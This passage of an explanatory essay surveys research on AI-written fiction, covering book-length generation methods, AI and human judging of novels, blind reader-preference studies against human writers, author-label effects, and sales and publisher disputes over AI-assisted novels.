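Models also tend to finish too soon. The same researchers had to revise their prompts to prevent this, and the final version told the models to avoid "bringing the story to an end". In *Lost in Stories*, GPT-4o wrote 1,241 words on average, even though the prompts asked for at least 8,000. GPT-5 usually reached the requested length, so this has become less of a problem. But telling a model not to finish only postpones the decision about where the book should end, and the model needs a plan to make that decision.

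### From an outline to a book

Systems that write whole books usually start with an outline, then draft one piece at a time and keep notes on what has happened. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Who Wrote the Book?* to produce 325 fiction and non-fiction books with ten models. They needed long examples to test software that identifies which model wrote a text.

For each book, the model first wrote an outline to fit a given genre and period, then wrote the book in segments. Each request included the outline, the previous segment and a running summary. The researchers also supplied passages from real books as examples. GPT-5.1 typically wrote a 4,100-word outline and 16 segments of about 4,400 words. DeepSeek's model wrote 40 segments of about 800 words.

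Length and cost are no longer serious obstacles. The books averaged 49,000 words, long enough to count as novels under SFWA's rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 88,100 words, almost exactly the same as a sample of 100 human books, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged only 20,500. The collection cost about $530, or $1.63 a book.

Shetty and colleagues also found that the generated books were about as varied in wording as the human ones, and took this as a sign of comparable quality. That goes too far, because a book can have varied wording and a terrible plot. One measure was how much the compression program gzip could shrink the text. But gzip only matches text against the previous 32,000 characters or so, so it would miss that chapters 2 and 9 contain the same scene.

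The running summary is a weak point of this method. If it leaves out a detail that isn't in the outline or the previous segment, the model cannot recover it. A summary of chapter 3 might include the detective's questioning of the widow but omit that she is left-handed, which is a serious omission if that detail identifies the murderer in chapter 30.

### Remembering who knows what

*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) describes NarraWorld, a system that keeps more detailed records. It stores facts about the story's world, what each character believes, which plotlines are still open, and some possible ways to continue them. Before each new passage, the system works out which records it will need for the scene, including ones not mentioned in the request.

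The separate record of beliefs prevents characters from acting on facts they haven't learned. In the researchers' example, Leo leaves a key in a drawer, and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away. A simpler memory stores only the key's latest location, so the next scene may have Leo walk straight to the book. NarraWorld also records that Leo still believes the key is in the drawer, so he looks there first, finds it empty and asks Mara about it.

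The researchers used GPT-5 to write 200 ConStory-Bench stories in segments. They also extended five story openings to 14 chapters and at least 40,000 words, three times each. The table compares NarraWorld with two simpler approaches. An AI judge produced these figures.

| What the writing model received | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Quality of 14-chapter stories (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Outline, running summary and previous passage | 1.35 | 69.6 |
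| All the earlier text | 0.20 | 85.0 |
| NarraWorld's memory | 0.19 | 90.2 |

The method in the first row is very close to the one that produced the 325 books, and it led to about seven times as many contradictions as giving the model all the earlier text. This suggests that those books contain quite a few contradictions, though nobody has counted them.

NarraWorld's advantage over the full text is much smaller. People counted almost the same rate of contradictions for both, at 0.095 and 0.096 per 10,000 words. Readers gave the 14-chapter stories 84.5 with NarraWorld and 80.1 with the full text, but there were only 15 stories per method. The AI judge scored the full text higher on worldbuilding and coherence, which is surprising because NarraWorld is meant to keep the story's world consistent. NarraWorld may be most useful when a story is too long for the model to take in, or when sending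 all of it each time would be too expensive.

Connecting events mattered more than storing facts. Removing the part of NarraWorld that groups events into scenes and plotlines lowered the quality score from 90.2 to 81.1, below the score for the full text. Removing the characters' beliefs instead lowered it to 86.0.

### Planning and revising before writing

A memory helps a model stay consistent with what it has already written, but it can't repair a weak plot. *Planning Beyond Text* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes Plotter, which revises the plot before writing any scenes. It represents the story as two diagrams, one of the events and how they cause or foreshadow each other, and one of the characters and their relationships. Three AI critics examine the theme, the characters and the plot, and an editing program then adds, removes or reconnects events.

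In one draft, a hero called Elias went straight from a defeat to a counter-attack. The critics objected that he had no clear motive and that his sudden leadership was unearned. The editor inserted events in which he admits his past arrogance, makes up with his partner and finds a way to mobilize a crowd. (Elias and Mara, from the NarraWorld example, are two of the three names that Hamilton and Mimno found all over AI fiction.)

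After each edit, ordinary software checks that no event causes itself through a chain of other events and that every event connects to both the beginning and the ending. These checks are reliable, but a dull plot can easily pass them. The second check also excludes episodes that lead nowhere, which good novels often include, so it may even encourage the tidy plots that StoryScope found typical of AI stories.

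Gu and colleagues compared Plotter with three other planning methods on 50 premises, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. When GPT-4.1 also wrote the scripts, it rated Plotter's narrative better in 72 to 92 percent of cases, depending on the competing method. When DeepSeek R1 wrote them, Plotter lost to Dramatron, an older system, on narrative by 48 to 52 percent. Human judges largely agreed with GPT-4.1's choices. The scripts were about 10,000 words long, so the results may not carry over to novels.

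More revision didn't always help. The share of distinct two-word sequences rose from 67 percent after one round to 79 percent after three, then fell to 64 percent after five. The share of edits that passed the checks also fell, from 96 to 83 percent. Three rounds cost $1.68 per script, about the same as a whole book by Shetty and colleagues.

Some models may already be better at planning than at prose, though the evidence here is one user's impressions. Kate found Opus 5 good at spotting holes in an outline but preferred an older version, Opus 4.6, for the writing itself. She was also impressed by how well Anthropic's Fable model planned and analysed stories, but considered it too expensive as a writing partner.

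### Who can judge a whole book?

At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word novel takes nearly seven hours to read. A researcher who wants ten people to read ten novels each needs almost 700 hours of reading. This is a major reason most studies use short passages.

Shetty and colleagues recruited ten volunteers to assess ten of their generated books, one from each model. The volunteers rated five passages from each book, then answered questions about the book as a whole. Coherence averaged 4.3 out of 5 for the passages but 3.8 for whole books. Engagement averaged 3.6 for the passages and 3.5 for whole books, and the books scored only 3.3 for complexity. The lower coherence score for whole books is consistent with quality declining over length, but the sample is tiny, and the volunteers didn't rate any human books for comparison.

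The raters also barely agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which like Cohen's kappa is 0 at chance level, was only 0.17. The researchers blame the subjective questions and the length of the books, which made the narrative hard to follow. They also point out that 70 percent of the ratings were within one point of each other, but two people who each picked 3, 4 or 5 at random would be that close 78 percent of the time.

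Even factual errors are hard for people to find across many stories. In *Lost in Stories*, two professional web novelists searched 200 stories containing 1,000 planted contradictions and found 171, while the AI checker found 550. But the novelists earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so the result reflects hurried reading more than what a careful editor can do. It also suggests that ordinary readers would miss many of a model's smaller contradictions.

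AI judges are fast, but they are poor at assessing a whole novel. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, collected 600 newly published novels and their average ratings on Goodreads, a website for readers' reviews. They tested several ways of scoring the books and measured agreement with the readers using Kendall's tau. It is based on pairs of books. If a judge puts a share *s* of the pairs in the same order as the readers, then, ignoring ties,

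tau = 2*s* − 1.

A judge who guesses gets half the pairs right and scores a tau of 0. The first four rows of the table show GPT-4o's results, and the last column converts tau back into the share of pairs judged correctly.

| Method | Tau | Pairs in the readers' order |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole book at once | 0.055 | 53% |
| Update one verdict after each chapter | 0.109 | 55% |
| Judge from a summary and excerpts | 0.134 | 57% |
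| Score each chapter and take the average | 0.152 | 58% |
| NovelCritique, a small model trained on reader reviews | 0.277 | 64% |

Models that read the whole book at once did barely better than guessing, even though the researchers tested this only on books short enough for the models to take in. GPT-4o's scores also changed from one run to the next, so the researchers averaged five runs. The models tended to praise books that readers disliked. *Remedial Magic*, a fantasy romance, had an average reader rating of 2.9 out of 5, but GPT-4o gave its characters a 4.

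GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may be better judges, but the two methods that worked best for GPT-4o have their own flaws. An average of chapter scores may miss that the ending fails to resolve the opening, and a summary leaves out nearly all the prose. Goodreads ratings are also an imperfect standard, since they come from people who chose the book and often already liked the genre. A judge that predicted these ratings perfectly would identify which novels please their usual readers, not necessarily which novels are good.

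## Which do readers prefer when they do not know the author?

General readers tend to choose the AI's version of a passage of a few hundred words when they don't know which version is human. Readers trained in creative writing strongly prefer the human version if the model works only from a prompt. In one careful experiment, however, these readers narrowly preferred the AI's version after researchers trained the model on the complete works of the author it was imitating.

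### Imitating fifty authors

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025, revised March 2026), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had AI models and 28 human writers imitate 50 celebrated authors, from Virginia Woolf to Sally Rooney. Nearly all the writers came from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing (MFAs). Three writers imitated each author, in excerpts of up to 450 words. They earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit.

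GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers: 20 samples of an author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate. The summary gave the events, and the writers and models had to put them into words. In the summary for Ottessa Moshfegh, for example, the narrator buys a video recorder on September 11, watches the footage repeatedly, and admires a woman who leaps from the North Tower and resembles her lost friend.

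In this first condition, in-context prompting, the models learned about the author only from the prompt. For the second, author fine-tuning, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happens in each passage. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose, leaving the passage they planned to use in the test out of the training data. Each of the 30 models wrote one excerpt, and the researchers tested it against the three human imitations of the same author.

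The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers from the United States and Britain. They chose the better written of two excerpts without knowing where either came from. In separate comparisons, they also saw the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to the author's style. Together they made 10,920 choices.

### What the odds ratios mean

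The study reports its results as odds ratios. If readers choose the AI's excerpt a share *p* of the time, the odds of choosing the AI are *p*/(1 − *p*) and the odds of choosing the human are (1 − *p*)/*p*. Dividing the first by the second gives

odds ratio = (*p*/(1 − *p*))².

An odds ratio of 1 means readers have no preference, and a higher value means they prefer the AI. The ratio is the square of the odds that a reader chooses the AI, so it makes preferences look stronger than they are. If readers choose the AI two times out of three, the odds are 2 to 1 and the odds ratio is 4.

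The table converts the odds ratios back into the share of choices that went to the AI.

| | Better written: odds ratio | AI's share | Closer in style: odds ratio | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, in-context prompting | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| General readers, in-context prompting | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Trained readers, author fine-tuning | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
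| General readers, author fine-tuning | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained readers' preference for human writing over excerpts from prompted models as six- to eight-fold. These readers chose the human excerpt a little under three times as often as the AI's. That is still a clear preference, and it fits two earlier papers led by Chakrabarty. According to the reader study's summary, *Art or Artifice?* (2024) found that prompted models couldn't match professionally trained writers, and *Can AI Writing Be Salvaged?* (2025) found that their prose was full of clichés and unnecessary explanation.

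After fine-tuning, trained readers preferred the model's writing for quality 58 percent of the time, up from 27 percent. That preference is slight, and the study's margin of error runs from about 52 to 63 percent. The preference for the model's style was much stronger but less surprising, because the fine-tuned model had learned from every book the imitated author had published, while the human imitators worked from 20 samples and whatever they had read before.

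The AI won more than half the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, and by a statistically clear margin for 21. These counts mostly reflect the general readers, who supplied seven of every eight judgements in the fine-tuned condition. Across the 30 authors, the amount of training text made almost no difference to how good the imitations were, even though the Haruki Murakami model learned from 22 books and the Tony Tulathimutte model from two. For six authors, the fine-tuned model did worse on quality than the prompted models had.

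### Detection, clichés and cost

Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts as AI, 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones, and none of the human ones. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 91 percent of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones.

Trained readers and Pangram seem to have reacted to some of the same features of the text. The more confident Pangram was that a prompted excerpt came from a model, the less often these readers chose it. Cliché density accounted for 16.4 percent of this relationship. After fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for 1.3 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. General readers didn't penalize detectable excerpts, whether the model was prompted or fine-tuned.

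The researchers conclude that fine-tuning reversed the trained readers' preference by removing such quirks. This is plausible, but clichés explain only about a sixth of the penalty trained readers gave the prompted excerpts, and all three stylistic features in the analysis together explain about a quarter.

Fine-tuning a model to imitate one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, with a range of $25 to $276. At their rate for excerpts, the study's human writers would have earned $25,000 for the same number of words. The researchers call the AI's 100,000 words raw text. Turning them into a novel would take planning, selection and editing, which the $81 does not cover.

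### Why trained and general readers disagree

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper, gives more detail on the readers' reasons. It used the same 28 writers but a smaller group of 131 general readers, and decided each pair by majority vote. Trained readers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7 percent of the prompted pairs, but the AI excerpt in 62 percent of the fine-tuned pairs.

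Every judge had to justify each choice. General readers often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for very long sentences. Trained readers wrote justifications about 60 percent longer and more often pointed to particular lines.

Two of the readers, for example, independently objected that an imitation of Annie Ernaux explained too much. It spells out that the narrator feels working-class and out of place. In the excerpt they preferred, the narrator watches a confident girl eat and remarks that in those days she didn't know what yogurt was.

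Trained readers could also admire specific qualities of AI prose. One praised the rhythm of a long sentence that the fine-tuned model's imitation of Marilynne Robinson builds up to, which starts "The wind was dying, the sun was sinking". The human imitation begins its thoughts about craving with "a fresh berry, plucked from a bush in the orchard".

Trained readers also agreed with one another more than general readers did. On the quality of the prompted excerpts, kappa (which is 0 at chance level) was 0.41 for trained readers and 0.08 for general readers. After fine-tuning, the figures were 0.67 and 0.12. The low agreement among general readers suggests that they had a mild overall preference for the AI's kind of prose but no shared view of which excerpts were best. Random choices would have given the AI 50 percent rather than 70, so the preference was real. Kappa can be low despite such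 a preference, and would be close to 0 if every reader had a 70 percent chance of choosing the AI in every pair.

The trained readers' judgments are not necessarily better than the general readers'. The trained readers had written the human excerpts themselves and had attended the same kind of programme as the people whose work they preferred. One of them told the researchers that MFA programmes make writers sound alike, much as AI does. The general readers are probably more like the people who buy most books, but they were paid about $15 an hour to compare fragments they hadn't chosen.

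### The writers find out

Some weeks later, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the 28 writers for about an hour each. Before the interview, each writer received ten pairs of excerpts in which another judge had preferred an AI's excerpt to the writer's own, and five in which the writer had preferred an AI's excerpt to a colleague's.

Several were shaken. One said she was "pretty horrified" and had thought she was better at recognizing AI writing. Another went back to his own work wondering, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" A third suspected she had judged mainly for readability and chosen the easier excerpt over the more original one. Some decided that writing is valuable for the thinking it requires, regardless of what readers think of the result.

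The selection of pairs must have influenced these reactions. No writer saw a pair they had won, although trained readers had preferred the human writing in most of the prompted comparisons. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how writers feel about losing to a machine, but weaker evidence of how often they lose.

### What a short imitation leaves open

The excerpts are about a page and a half long. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that this is enough to isolate voice and quality, which a writer has to sustain in any longer work. They also write that current models can't balance plot, theme and coherence over thousands of words, though they expect this to change. Readers who prefer a model's excerpts may therefore still prefer human writing at the length of a novel, where that balance is harder to keep.

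The task also suited a model unusually well. The prompt supplied the events, and another writer had already invented the voice, as Han Kang had for the model fine-tuned on her books. Although writers learn by imitation, a novelist's main work is to decide what happens and find a voice for it.

The AI beat other writers' imitations of the novelists, not the novelists' own work, which might have been harder to beat. The researchers left out the original passages because readers might recognize them or find them online. The imitators were mostly between 25 and 35 and worked for a flat fee. One of them said of the task, "on some level I'm viewing it as labor".

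The fine-tuned excerpts received some help too, so readers weren't judging the model's unaided writing. The researchers generated a new excerpt when the first one left out part of the required content or copied the author's text. They then had the ordinary GPT-4o correct grammar, typing errors and "any other awkward construction/ logical inconsistency". The human writers had no editor. This doesn't make the test unfair as a measure of what the technology can do, because anyone using a fine-tuned model could easily add the same step.

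The study used only one excerpt from each fine-tuned model, so it can't show whether these models repeat themselves. A model that imitates Junot Díaz convincingly once might produce much the same paragraph the next ten times. The results for fine-tuned models come from only 30 short texts, regardless of how many people read them.

The models date from 2024. The 0.13 among trained readers probably needs updating most, because it measures what those models could do from a prompt alone. Newer models may do better, but StoryScope detected 2026 models almost perfectly from their raw text, which suggests that their prose is still distinctive.

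### Flash fiction, a newspaper quiz and a novelist's trial

Other blind tests are less rigorous but point in a similar direction. *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (Lawrence, 2025) describes a test with eight very short stories about a demon. ChatGPT 5 wrote four of them, and the fantasy authors Mark Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron wrote the others. Together, these four authors had sold around 15 million books. One of the AI prompts asked for little more than a 350-word fantasy in a modern setting and a literary style.

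About 3,000 people voted on whether a human or an AI wrote the first story, but only 1,129 went on to rate the eighth. Most voters were right about three stories and wrong about three, and voters were split on the other two. ChatGPT wrote the highest-rated story, and its stories had a higher average rating than the human ones. One author who took the test guessed the origin of five stories, got four wrong, and picked two AI stories as the best.

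Lawrence ran a similar test two years earlier with an older model (Lawrence, 2023). AI wrote two of the three top-rated pieces, but the human authors did better overall. The change in results suggests that models improved, although the stories and voters were also different.

Lawrence stresses that the test wasn't scientific. He and his colleagues usually write long series, and they wrote these pieces fairly quickly. *AIs can beat human fiction writers because humans are bad at writing fiction*, a blog post on the results, considers only one of the eight stories competent, one written by a human. The post quotes the winning AI story, in which a demon at a bus stop is "idly licking the condensation as if tasting the air for secrets". On this view, the AI won against weak competition. A test with specialists in very short fiction would be more informative.

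In March 2026, the *New York Times* published a quiz with five pairs of passages. More than 86,000 readers took part, and 54 percent preferred the AI's text, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. Here the human passages were by major authors. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* lists how readers split on each one:

| Human passage | Preferred the human | Preferred the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% | 50% |
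| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 51% | 49% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 35% | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 56% | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 52% | 48% |

These splits average 51 percent for the AI, a little below the 54 percent, perhaps because they date from a different day. The AI's lead comes entirely from the science writing. Without Sagan, the average falls to 48 percent, so readers of the fiction and poetry were almost evenly divided.

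The set-up favoured the AI, which makes its even split with McCarthy or Mantel less remarkable. The blogger mleddy points out in *AI or Humans?* (2026) that the AI, Claude, chose the human passages before writing its own versions, and that not all of its choices were especially good. A passage from *Wolf Hall* also loses the context of the pages before it, while Claude could write a version that stood alone. FlowingData's *AI or human writing passages* (2026) says that such short extracts don't require sustained coherence and that longer ones would probably favour human writers.

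In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) gave 20 readers three complete stories, one by Alberto Moravia and two by ChatGPT-4o. The AI stories got slightly higher ratings, and more readers chose one of them as their favourite than chose Moravia's. But because two of the three stories were by AI, readers choosing at random would have picked an AI story two-thirds of the time.

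The journalist and novelist Vauhini Vara informally tested Chakrabarty's method for a 2025 *New Yorker* essay, "What If Readers Like A.I.-Generated Fiction?" According to Chakrabarty and colleagues' account, even accomplished novelists struggled to tell imitations by fine-tuned models from human writing. The test was too informal to provide a reliable percentage, but it suggests that this difficulty isn't limited to graduate students.

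Some retellings also overstate the findings. Literary Hub's *Vauhini Vara and Karan Mahajan*, an introduction to a podcast about the essay, says writing students preferred AI imitations of Díaz and others "to the writers themselves". In the two published studies, the students preferred the AI imitations to imitations by other students.

### What happens when readers see a label

All these results depend on readers not knowing the author. In real life, they often see the author's name on the cover, and believing that AI wrote something makes people like it less.

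*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), by Manav Raj, Rob Seamans and Berg, is the largest test of how readers' beliefs about a text's author affect their ratings. Its 16 experiments, with 27,491 people, changed only those beliefs and kept the text the same. Ratings fell when readers thought AI had written the text or helped write it, by an average of 6.2 percent according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works. Readers seemed to find the supposed AI writing less authentic. The experiments don't measure the quality of AI writing, because the text didn't change, as Raj told PsyPost in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*.

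*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) appears to contradict this. Todasco and Cesare gave each of 254 readers one of two stories by Claude, both about 200 words long, and attributed it to a human author, to Claude or to nobody. The label made no statistically reliable difference to the ratings, which averaged 4.72 on a seven-point scale with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with none.

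But 4.52 is about 4 percent below 4.72, close to the 6.2 percent in the much larger study. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that their experiment was too small to detect an effect of this size, so the two results are compatible. The low score for the unlabelled story is odd but may be due to chance.

The label had a much clearer effect on how much work readers thought the story took. They estimated that the human author had spent 148 minutes on it and Claude 6 minutes. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very large guesses.) Readers who imagined more work also tended to enjoy the story more, whichever label they saw. People who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when it had Claude's name on it, while those who liked AI showed little or no such reluctance.

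Believing that AI wrote a text can lower readers' ratings of it even when a person wrote it. In an earlier study of short synopses, *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024), researchers told one group of readers that AI had written every synopsis, although people had written half of them. These readers gave lower readability scores to both the human and the AI synopses.

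Author labels sway AI judges even more than they sway people. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) compared judgements of literary style under different labels. A human label gave a text an advantage of 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 points among AI models. An experiment that uses a model as its judge therefore has to hide the author from the model too.

In a Villanova University study, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg had 1,682 people read six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, with true or false author labels. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6 percent higher for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement, and liked them most when they wrongly believed a person had written them. The AI stories' advantage is about the same size as the average disclosure penalty, so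 an honest label might roughly cancel it out. The comparison is loose, though, because the two studies used different stories and scales.

Lower ratings may not mean fewer sales. In a 2025 study described in News Minimalist's *Study reveals people value AI stories equally to human ones*, more than 650 people read a story by ChatGPT. Half believed the author Jason Brown had written it. Both groups were equally willing to spend time and money to read the rest.

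### A blind test of whole novels

There seems to be no published blind comparison of complete AI and human novels, although a small one could easily have been missed. Mauk, in *A simple question about AI and art*, asks why nearly all attempts to prove AI's literary ability use short excerpts that imitate particular writers. Part of the answer is practical. Lawrence says he couldn't have persuaded enough people to read eight 20,000-word novellas, or busy authors to write them. He is certain that the humans would have won every time, but nobody has tested this.

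A convincing test would need many novels on each side. Ten thousand readers comparing one AI novel with one human novel would show which of those two books people preferred, but very little about AI novels in general. Twenty of each, all in one genre and of similar length, would be a reasonable start. The human novels should be books that publishers have accepted but not yet released, so that readers can't recognize them or look them up.

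The researchers would have to fix the method for producing the AI novels in advance and enter every book it produced, since choosing the best of 50 would add a human editor's judgement. If a person is allowed to revise the outline or the prose, the study should report how many hours that took, because with enough revision it could become a test of a human novelist with a fast assistant. The human and AI novels should also receive the same copy-editing.

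Readers should be people who normally read the genre, and they should be free to give up. The page where they stop may be more informative than a rating, especially if many of them quit the AI novels halfway through. The researchers should also ask each reader to guess whether a person or an AI wrote the book, because a reader who recognizes typical AI choices, such as a character named Elara or a lighthouse setting, may no longer be reading blind. Some readers should get several AI novels in a row, because they can't notice sameness between books after reading only one.

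Paying readers for this would cost about $60,000. If 15 people read each of the 40 novels, at a little under seven hours a book, they would spend about 4,000 hours reading, and Chakrabarty and colleagues paid general readers $15 an hour. Finding the money would probably be easier than obtaining 20 unpublished human novels and making sure that paid readers don't have a chatbot read the books for them.

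A cheaper first experiment could compare human and AI stories of 500, 5,000 and 20,000 words, which take about 2, 20 and 80 minutes to read. If models do worse as stories get longer, readers should choose the AI stories less often at each step, and the results would give some idea of the length at which readers start to prefer the human ones.

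## What has happened to novels written with AI?

Many novels written with AI are already on sale, so the book trade provides some evidence about whole books, which tests of short passages can't. On Amazon, self-published novels with a lot of apparent AI text sell about half as many copies per title as those with none, though a few have sold very well. Publishers and a prize jury have also admired novels that they later dropped over suspected AI use. In these disputed cases, it isn't known how much of the text a model wrote.

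### Hundreds of romances

The best-known producer of AI novels is a South African writer who uses the pseudonym Coral Hart. She has published 371 titles since February 2025, many of them romances, according to The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026), which carries an interview by the news agency AFP. That is about three books every five days. Hart had already worked in publishing for 14 years and written several dozen books without AI.

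She chooses the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines, and her system then drafts the whole book in one sequence. When she started, she could get only a paragraph at a time, usually with two or three prompts. She considers ChatGPT good at dialogue but terrible at prose, and Claude good at story structure but bad at writing sexual desire. The first draft is generally poor. AI edits it for structure and then for continuity, fixing dropped plot threads and characters whose eyes change colour. A human proofreader then removes any remaining "AI tells" and does some rewriting.

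Hart says that people who simply ask a chatbot for a book will get "a flaming dumpster fire of trash". Her novels are therefore evidence only of what models can do under an experienced publisher's direction.

Her sales figures are hard to assess. She estimates that she has sold more than a million books and says she earned over $1 million in the first ten months of 2026. One novel reached Amazon's top 100. But the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy earlier reported that she had produced 200 romances in one year and sold some 50,000 copies, or about 250 per title. A million copies of 371 titles would be about 2,700 per title. Her sales may have risen sharply in 2026, or the million may include her older books. She also has a reason to advertise her success, since she has trained several hundred people in her method and is about to launch software for AI authors.

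The same MIT group describes Bill Johns, who has 445 books on Amazon, all written entirely by ChatGPT, some of which have never sold a copy.

### How much self-published fiction contains AI text?

Hart and Johns could be unusual, so a large sample is more informative. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,419 novels and other genre fiction titles, nearly all self-published, that went on sale on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers drew the sample at random within each genre and release period. They obtained the full texts from authors, libraries and Amazon, and ran every chapter through the AI detector Pangram.

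Pangram divides a text into short stretches, called windows, and labels each one. A book's score is

score = 100 × (windows not labelled "Human Written") / (all windows).

If Pangram labels 140 of a novel's 200 windows "Human Written", the novel scores 30 percent. The researchers describe any book that scores above 25 percent as having "substantial" AI text, and 20 percent of the sample scored that high. A book in this group can still be mostly human-written. Only 15 percent of the books scored above 50 percent, and nearly 1,000, or about 7 percent, scored above 90, according to Fortune's report on the study (Rogelberg (2026), in *They’re likely to get squeezed*).

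Detector errors probably don't explain the main result. In a large evaluation, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04 percent of human texts. If that rate applied to each window independently, a human novel with 300 windows would have about an 11 percent chance of at least one false flag, so some of the books with low scores may contain no AI text. The same novel would have almost no chance of scoring above 25 percent. In practice, though, errors aren't independent, because a human author whose style resembles a model's could trigger the detector repeatedly.

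The score could also be too high for authors who wrote their own prose and had a model polish it, and too low for those who hid their use of AI. Pangram almost never detected fine-tuned models' prose in the imitation experiment described earlier.

The 20 percent applies only to self-published genre fiction with some sales activity. Chakrabarty and colleagues left out titles that never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million, and AI may have written a larger share of those. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* reports on a broader study by the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, which found that new e-book releases on Amazon nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025. About half of the 2025 books in their study contained some AI text, according to The Week's *When bots write books* (2026). That figure isn't comparable with the 20 percent because it covers more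 kinds of books, counts any AI text, and is based only on 1,000-word previews.

More generally, *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that such estimates depend on detectors whose accuracy varies sharply with how someone produced the text.

### How well these books sell

A major publisher gave Chakrabarty's team daily Amazon sales figures. The table covers each book's pre-orders and roughly its first three months on sale. The last column is each group's share of sales divided by its share of books, so 1 is average.

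| Share of text flagged | Share of books | Share of sales | Sales per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 1.14 |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 0.95 |
| 25 to 50% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0.85 |
| Over 50% | 15.0% | 7.9% | 0.53 |

The more AI text a book contained, the worse it sold on average. Weak prose may be one reason, but people who produce a book in a day or two may also spend less on covers and advertising. Books with AI text also tended to come out later, when they had more competitors.

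Books with substantial AI text went from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20 percent of the sample's sales by the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one sold 80,431 copies in a year and brought in $643,000 before Amazon's commission. The study doesn't name the book or give its score, so a person may have written up to three quarters of it.

AI books might also take sales from human authors even if they aren't as good. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the number of books with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold over the period, while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. This comparison exaggerates the problem because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. The number on sale would have grown 13-fold even if authors had published at a constant rate, and most books sell fewer copies as they age.

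A fairer comparison uses only each book's launch period. Between 2023 and 2025, average launch revenue for books with no AI text fell in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35 percent in the eighth, which combines fantasy, the supernatural and horror, and where AI text appeared latest and was least common. This fits the idea that AI books are crowding out human ones, but the researchers acknowledge that they have shown only an association.

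### Novels that publishers dropped

A book that a publisher has chosen may be better evidence of quality than a self-published one, because an editor has compared it with many others. In several recent cases, the publisher or agent later withdrew support over suspected AI use.

In March 2026, Hachette cancelled the American release of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, after allegations that she had used AI to write it. The company also removed the book from its website, Amazon and British shops. Rogelberg reports that Ballard denied using AI for the novel. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention an independent analysis that found the book largely AI-generated. Such an analysis can show that prose resembles a model's, but it can't establish how the author worked. Hachette's decision doesn't prove the allegation either, since a publisher may drop a book because the suspicion alone is too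 damaging.

Fourteen publishers bid for the American rights to *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, a crime novel by Jerry Falade, a Nigerian-born graduate student. An imprint of Macmillan won with an offer of more than $2 million. The Week reports that the deal collapsed in July 2026 after Falade's agents told the publisher that they could no longer support the book because of concerns about AI. Falade says he used AI only for research, and he argues that the cancellation was racially motivated.

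### Thélyson Orélien and the Prix Goncourt

The most prominent case is *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die"), a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien. It won the French bookseller FNAC's prize for best novel and was among the 16 novels on the first list for the Prix Goncourt, France's most famous literary award. Then an anonymous X account called "Balance ton Claude" accused Orélien of using AI to write almost all of it. An analysis with the AI detector Pangram supported the accusation, according to Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026). Pangram's developer had no doubt that the text contained AI writing but acknowledged that the result was statistical and somewhat uncertain.

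The Académie Goncourt removed Thélyson Orélien's novel from its selection on 25 September 2026, after the book's promotion had stopped in Canada (Boursorama's *Thélyson Orélien sorti de la sélection du Goncourt* (2026)). The academy said in a statement that the book was in all likelihood very largely the product of AI. Noovo Info's *L’Académie Goncourt retire le roman de Thélyson Orélien de sa sélection* (2026) reports that the academy wanted to protect the prize's integrity and its own.

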